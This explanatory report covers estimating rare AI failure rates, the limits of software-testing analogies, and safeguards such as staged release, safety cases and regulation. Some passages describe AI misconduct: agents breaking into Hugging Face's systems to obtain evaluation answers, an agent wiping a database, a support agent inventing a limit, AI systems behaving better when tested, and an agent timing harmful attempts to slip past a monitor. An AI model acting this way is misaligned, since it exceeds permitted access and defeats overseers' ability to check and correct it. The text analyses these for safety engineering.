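The largest gain in efficiency comes from *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which estimated probabilities as low as 10^−9. For events rarer than 10^−7, its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. The events were simple, such as a given token appearing anywhere in a short text. The estimates could therefore be checked, because a model outputs the probability of every possible next token at each step, including those it doesn't choose.

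| Study | Failure or event | Lowest probability checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | A given token, from a random input | About 10^−9 | Importance sampling beat extrapolation, after an adjustment |
| Angell and colleagues | Harmful answer | About 10^−4 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Harmful answer | About 10^−5 | Up to 30 times fewer samples, for sorting requests |
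| Reichherzer and colleagues | Insecure code | A few in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Liu and colleagues | Toxic story | About 10^−5 | About twice as efficient, with a good guide |
| Yang and colleagues | A given token in a short text | About 10^−9 | Over 800 times as efficient for the rarest tokens |

The savings are not directly comparable, since the studies used different models and measured success differently. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) adapted methods from statistical physics. They asked, for instance, how often a model trained on simple children's stories writes something very hard to read. Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events and report that it found no examples of events with a probability below about 10^−5.

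### What all these estimates assume

Estimators can measure a low failure rate with far less testing than direct counting, if the tester knows the operational profile, has a reliable way to judge whether an output is a failure, and has specified in advance which behaviour to look for.

The operational profile matters because an estimate applies only to one query or one collection of queries. Angell and colleagues' rewordings show how much difference a small change to a query can make, and attackers deliberately search for wordings that cause failures. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic as it changes, which would help with gradual changes but not with an attack that nobody has tried yet.

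The judge's errors limit how rare a failure anyone can measure. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless answers, the estimate will be about 11 times too high, however many samples the tester takes. A single mistake can distort the estimate more in importance sampling. In the earlier example with one form of failure, each real failure has a weight of 0.001, while a harmless answer has a weight of about 1.1. One false alarm among 500 answers would make the estimate more than 20 times too high.

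To show that a judge raises fewer than one false alarm in a million harmless answers, a tester would need to see it pass about three million of them with no mistakes. This is why the probabilities near 10^−9 all concern tokens, which a program can recognise without error. For harmful answers, direct evidence supports the published methods only down to probabilities of about 10^−5.

The behaviour must be defined beforehand because the altered model or the forecast is built around that definition. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when the definition is later widened, by reusing samples collected for very toxic stories to estimate how often milder ones occurred. Angell and colleagues' method gave a figure 58% too low because it had concentrated on very toxic stories. The best versions of Liu and colleagues' method were within about 2%. But even those versions needed somebody to supply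 the new definition, and before April 2025 nobody at Cursor would have thought to measure how often a support agent invents a limit on devices.

An AI auditor could supply the definition by finding the behaviour, and an estimator could then measure how often it occurs. The second step is largely untested for agents. Estimates so far mostly cover single answers or short texts, while an agent's task can involve hundreds of steps and depend on what its tools return. Importance sampling becomes much harder over that length because the weights for each token multiply. If the original and altered models' probabilities differ by 1% on each token, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

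## How far do the lessons of software carry over to learned systems?

Nobody can yet measure the rarest failures of AI agents directly, so people often reason about them from experience with ordinary software. The argument usually goes like this:

1. Good testing leaves some faults in ordinary programs, even when engineers have a specification.
2. A learned system has no full specification.
3. Nobody can read a learned system's logic as a programmer reads code.
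4. A learned system accepts a wider range of inputs.
5. Passing the same tests therefore gives less assurance about a learned system than about an ordinary program.

### Do the premises hold?

There is good evidence that faults survive careful testing. Amazon's engineers had reviewed and tested DynamoDB extensively before model checking revealed a fault that could lose data. Some other famous failures are weaker evidence because the testing had obvious gaps. CrowdStrike, for example, had not tested a specific pattern in the 21st input field.

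Learned systems and ordinary software differ less in how fully they are specified than the argument implies. Most testers of ordinary software have no formal specification either, and some learned systems, such as collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, have exact requirements. The premise that learned systems lack a full specification fits open-ended work best, such as summarizing a contract or answering a customer's question.

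Readable code also helps less than one might hope in finding faults before they cause a failure. OpenSSL's code was public throughout the two years it contained the Heartbleed fault. Readability matters more after a failure, when a programmer can trace the cause and correct it. For a learned system, the cause may lie somewhere in the training data. FineWeb, a public collection of web text for training language models, contains about 11 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 85,000 years to read it all, and even then could only guess which pages had led to a particular mistake.

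Even a small file parser accepts more possible inputs than anyone could count. The number of inputs matters less than whether a tester can work out which ones the system treats alike. Anyone who reads the payroll program's code can see that it handles days 1 to 365 in the same way, so testing one ordinary day and day 366 covers nearly everything. Nobody can sort the questions people ask a language model into such groups. Angell and colleagues found that even two wordings of the same request can carry very different risks.

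If testers draw 3,000 tasks at random from real use and see no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, whether a payroll program or a language model did the work. But testers can also combine the payroll program's results with knowledge of its code to draw conclusions about inputs that nobody tried. They can draw far fewer such conclusions about a language model.

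Conservative Bayesian inference shows the same difference, because its low limits on future failures depend on the assessor's initial confidence that the program has no faults. An assessor who is sure that a language model has some fault can't get low limits this way. If the model has a chance u of passing n trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next n is 1 − u, which is close to 100% when u is small. The assessor then needs another well-founded belief, such as a limit on how often the fault causes failures.

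### When coping is better than stopping

Learned systems often cope with inputs that would stop an ordinary program. A language model can usually interpret a question full of spelling mistakes, and a model given the French Bee flight plan would probably have identified the second DVL as the one in France.

But a system that copes with unexpected input can also fail silently. *The valley of medium reliability*, an essay on occasional failures, gives the example of Amazon's search, which usually finds a book even if the customer gets every word of the title wrong. One search for "25 Universal Design Principles", intended to find the book *Universal Principles of Design*, returned a massage machine as the top result.

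Whether a system should try to handle unusual inputs or reject them depends on how much harm a silent error does. Suppose 100 inputs in every million are unusual. A strict program rejects all of them, while a learned system handles 99 correctly and gets one wrong without warning. The learned system is better unless a silent error does more than 100 times as much harm as a rejection. In air traffic control, typing in a rejected flight plan takes about a minute, but a false route could contribute to a collision. A strict program is better there, as long as it can set one plan aside and continue with the rest.

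Coping can also hide faults from developers, as Claude's recoveries from isolated mistakes did in August 2025.

### More tests and cheaper failures

A developer can give a model millions of test tasks, while a rocket's builders can conduct only a few launches. This advantage shrinks when the model also has millions of users, and the developer must collect new evidence of reliability for each new model. If a developer replaces its model every three months and a certain failure never occurs in use during that time, the developer can conclude only that the failure probably averages less than one a month across the service.

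Most individual chatbot failures do very little harm. Large software companies sell useful programs that have many faults, which they fix as customers find them. The reliability people need depends on the job. Few people would accept a word processor that lost one document in a thousand, but a program that suggests titles for a story can fail one time in ten and still be worth using.

A single failure can be expensive, though. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million and did not survive as an independent company.

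Failures that each do little harm also add up when many people depend on the same system. Zachary Pruckowski notes that three to five products dominate the markets for browser engines, web servers and databases, and expects one AI system to take at least 40% of its market. Suppose 1,000 doctors each overlook a different dangerous combination of medicines. A patient who asks another doctor will probably get the right answer. If all 1,000 rely on a model that overlooks one combination, every patient who takes that combination is at risk, and a second opinion from another of these doctors will not help.

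Repairs to learned systems are also less certain than repairs to ordinary software. After a programmer corrects the payroll program, the date that caused the failure becomes a permanent test, and other programmers can read the new code to check that it fixes the cause. Ordinary repairs can fail too, and Frequentis Comsoft lost a useful check by rewriting its code. After developers retrain a model, they can confirm only that the unwanted behaviour no longer appears in the prompts they try, and another wording may still trigger it.

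Greater reliability can even make a system more dangerous for a while. *The valley of medium reliability* argues that people prepare for a system that fails often but trust one that fails occasionally. For instance, drivers treated early GPS directions as suggestions, then began to follow them blindly when they were better but still sometimes wrong. The essay offers examples rather than measurements, but simple arithmetic shows how this could happen:

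| Share of answers that are wrong | Share of answers that users check | Wrong answers that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |

In this example, reducing errors from 10% to 1% nearly doubles the number that get through. According to the essay, AI failures also become stranger as they become rarer, which would make them harder for users to anticipate.

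### Accidents and directed failures

Another objection is that the comparison with software is too reassuring. Reliability engineering treats failures as accidents, which don't adapt to the precautions against them. But a capable AI system with the wrong aims could fail by looking for actions that its safeguards don't stop.

A computer can detect random damage to a file by storing a 32-bit checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents. Such damage has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the checksum correct. But someone who alters the file on purpose can calculate a new checksum and store that too. A digital signature prevents this because the attacker cannot produce a valid one without a secret key.

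The same problem affects an AI agent with a monitor. Suppose the agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and the monitor misses 1% of these attempts. If the misses are random, one task in a million ends in harm. If the agent can predict which attempts the monitor will miss and makes only those, one task in 10,000 ends in harm, the same as with no monitor. The monitor's 99% success rate on accidental failures would not measure this risk.

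A failure can be directed without any hostility towards people. Shoppers looking for the cheapest fare find airlines' pricing mistakes without meaning the airline any harm, and an agent that searches hard for a high score will tend to find similar gaps. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were only trying to get the answers to an evaluation, and according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target the company. The incident shows that agents can get around a barrier in pursuit of an ordinary goal, but not how often a released product would do this, because these agents were running with reduced safeguards.

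Testing for directed failure is harder because an AI system, unlike a car in a crash test, may recognise the test and behave better during it. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky compares this with the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while hiding his drug use. *Giving AIs safe motivations* adds that the most important test may be too dangerous to run. To find out whether an AI system would refuse a real opportunity to escape human control, its developers would have to give it one, and they might not be able to recover if the system took it.

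One argument about directed failure is more hopeful. The largest catastrophes would probably take a long series of competent actions, which a random mistake is unlikely to produce. A system capable of those actions would also be good at handling unfamiliar situations, so it should understand what people want even in unusual cases. But it might not pursue what people want, because training could give it an excellent grasp of human wishes and still reward it for something else.

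Security is therefore the better guide for controls that a capable agent might work around, but reliability engineering is still better for failures that had nothing to do with anyone's aims, such as Claude's routing error or Waymo's overloaded assistants.

### Will AI be tested like other software?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *AI Risk Again* (2023) that ordinary testing would probably be enough. He described most computer systems as "very well tested" to make sure they serve their owners' goals. He expected the transition to an economy dominated by AI to take about a decade, which would give engineers plenty of time to notice problems. He also argued that people learn to control a technology mainly by using it, and that nobody in 1500 could have done much to prepare for the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century.

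Pruckowski replied that software is much less well tested than this suggests. Besides Heartbleed, Pruckowski pointed to Log4Shell, a fault that lasted more than seven years in a widely used Java logging library. It let an attacker run code on a server by sending text for the server to log.

This reply is strong evidence against "very well tested", but weaker evidence against the rest of Hanson's argument, because engineers repaired both faults and the internet survived. But both faults stayed hidden because ordinary customers had no reason to send the malicious messages that would trigger them. Years of normal use would likewise provide little evidence about a directed failure that occurs only when a learned system has an opportunity.

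The debate continued in the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), an essay that disputes Hanson's reliance on economic trends. Hanson wrote that companies track their revenue closely, so they would soon investigate if unhappy customers left. A programmer answered that companies often cannot tell which faults cost them money, and that customers may have few alternatives. A system hiding its aims would also have no reason to reduce revenue before it acted.

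The programmer added that techniques such as fuzzing and property-based testing do not transfer easily to learned systems. This was too pessimistic about property-based testing, since metamorphic tests have found many errors in neural networks, but about right for coverage-guided fuzzing. The programmer also complained that developers had no way to stop a training run automatically when a model showed signs of danger. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though someone or something must still recognise the danger first.

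Hanson made a better point in the same discussion, which was that critics cannot use a system's superhuman intelligence to explain why its owners failed to notice it becoming superhuman. Warning signs should appear while a system is still clumsy, and the break-in at Hugging Face was arguably one. These signs give testers a chance, provided developers slow down or change course when they see them. Hanson could still say in 2023 that chatbots were nothing like agents that act on their own plans, but that reassurance is now out of date.

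People are part of these systems too, and they may be less dependable than either side assumes. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, drew an analogy with machine learning to suggest that people probably behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define region of possible situations, and badly in many situations outside it. He didn't present this as a measurement, but it fits the Therac-25 operator, who had learned to press "proceed" after harmless error messages, and the Waymo assistant who wrongly said that a vehicle wasn't a school bus. A person who approves an agent's actions therefore also has an operational profile, and a good record with routine requests may not carry over to unusual ones.

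### Limiting the damage

Some precautions are useful even if nobody knows which fault will cause the next failure.

In a staged release, a developer gives a new version to a few customers first. This would have greatly reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's update. How much it helps depends on how often the fault causes a failure. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day and sends 1% of them to the new version:

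| The new version fails once in | Average wait for the first failure at 1% | Failures after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks | 2.4 hours | 1,000 a day |
| 100,000 tasks | 10 days | 10 a day |
| 10 million tasks | 2.7 years | 1 every 10 days |

A release stage that lasts a week will expose common failures and miss most rare ones. Microsoft's faulty update spread gradually over several weeks and still caused an outage months later. With a learned system, the developer must also be able to recognise a wrong answer, or the first failure will pass unnoticed. A system that behaves well until it has wide access could also pass every early stage. Staged release can cause trouble when old and new versions run side by side. At Knight Capital, staff installed the new code on only seven of eight servers, and the eighth sent the unwanted orders.

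Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, shortened Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 once engineers found a good copy of the feature file. To roll back a learned system, its developer must keep the old model running, along with the instructions and tools that worked with it. But rollback doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Returning to an earlier model would not have restored the database that Replit's agent wiped. Agents therefore also need reversible actions, such as moving files to a recovery folder instead of deleting them, and backups that staff have practised restoring.

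Restricting the operating conditions could have saved Ariane 5. If the alignment function had stopped at lift-off, it would never have run at horizontal speeds it could not handle. Waymo used a similar restriction in 2026, when it limited where and when its cars could drive after one entered a flooded road. A restriction works only if something can reliably detect when it applies. Software can compare a car's position with a map and a weather report. Deciding whether a customer is asking for medical advice is harder, and the program that decides may be another learned system with rare failures of its own.

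Simple independent checks, such as the Therac-20's hardware interlocks, have one of the best records of any safeguard. Checking a result is often much easier than producing it, so a short program can verify that a route planned by a complicated one enters UK airspace before leaving it. A similar check on an AI agent might refuse any payment above a set amount. The check must not rely on the agent's account of what it is doing, and the agent must have no other way to make the payment.

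Incident reporting could have prevented some of the Therac-25 injuries. According to Leveson and Turner, when the hospital in Tyler asked about earlier accidents, AECL said it knew of no other overdoses, although patients at three other hospitals had already received them. To be useful, a report about a learned system needs to include the exact version of the model, its instructions, the conversation and the tools it used, because repeating the prompt later may produce a different answer. Investigators also need the number of tasks that went well to work out how common failures are.

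### Safety cases

A safety case combines such measures and evidence in one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers identify hazards, or possible sources of harm, and try to eliminate each one. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity and record the remaining risk. A named person or organisation must then decide whether to accept that risk.

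Here is how part of a safety case might look for an office agent that deletes old files:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot delete anything outside one folder | A proof about the program that carries out deletions | The agent has another way to reach the disk |
| It deletes a wrong file in at most 1 task in 10,000 | 30,000 representative tasks without a wrong deletion | Real tasks differ from the tests, or reviewers miss errors |
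| Staff can recover a wrongly deleted file | Regular exercises in restoring files | The backup fails, or nobody notices until it has expired |

The last column matters as much as the others because it lists what engineers need to watch for after release. If the office gives the agent a new tool, the first claim may become false even though nobody has changed the proof.

British regulators often require companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company may stop when reducing them further would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues point out that this standard becomes difficult to apply to AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. If someone treats the harm as practically infinite, even a tiny probability seems to justify any expense.

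Their main criticism is that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Many proposed safety cases for AI argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests revealed no dangerous behaviour. In aviation, the argument also covers the careful decisions engineers made throughout the aircraft's design and the monitoring that operators continue until they retire it. A comparable argument for a language model would include decisions about its training data and the conditions under which its developers would change or stop the training.

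This criticism is fair, but aircraft engineers can predict the effects of a design decision far better than AI developers can. A developer who removes weapons research from the training data can't calculate how much dangerous ability will remain. The argument that an AI system is safe will therefore probably have to rely more on tests than the same argument for an aircraft, which makes the limitations of those tests more serious.

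A safety case can also become what critics call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger, and the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people preparing the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who fears that writing safety cases would distort developers' thinking and would prefer them to concentrate on collecting evidence. One remedy is to pay independent reviewers to look for flaws in the argument.

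OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, by 18 November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before release.

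Applying safety cases during training addresses part of the criticism by Feakins and colleagues, since an agent can do damage before release. But a nuclear operator has to satisfy an outside regulator, while OpenAI wrote its own requirements and decides whether it has met them.

### Standards and law

ISO 26262, the established standard for car electronics, mainly covers hazards caused by malfunctioning components. A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise even when a system works as designed, such as when a camera system mistakes a painted wall for open road. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case for driverless vehicles and continued monitoring after release, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

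The EU's 2022 rules for approving driverless vehicles suggest a limit of one death in ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing from driving alone that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. A thousand cars that each drove ten hours a day would need more than eight years, during which their software would change many times. Manufacturers therefore also have to rely on simulations, design arguments and less serious incidents.

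The aviation software standard DO-178C (2011) requires developers to trace each requirement to the code and tests that cover it. For the most critical software, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. This works well for code with many branches. A neural network may have almost none, so a handful of tests could satisfy the rule while showing very little. In November 2025, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published a proposal for detailed guidance on AI and invited comments on it.

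The EU AI Act covers a much wider range of products. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to test them (including with deliberate attacks), reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. For high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, the Act will require risk management, operating records, human oversight and resistance to errors. These duties were to begin in August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to separate legislation.

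California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with both laws. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models that only its staff use and that might get around human oversight. Neither law sets a maximum failure rate or a number of tests that a model must pass.
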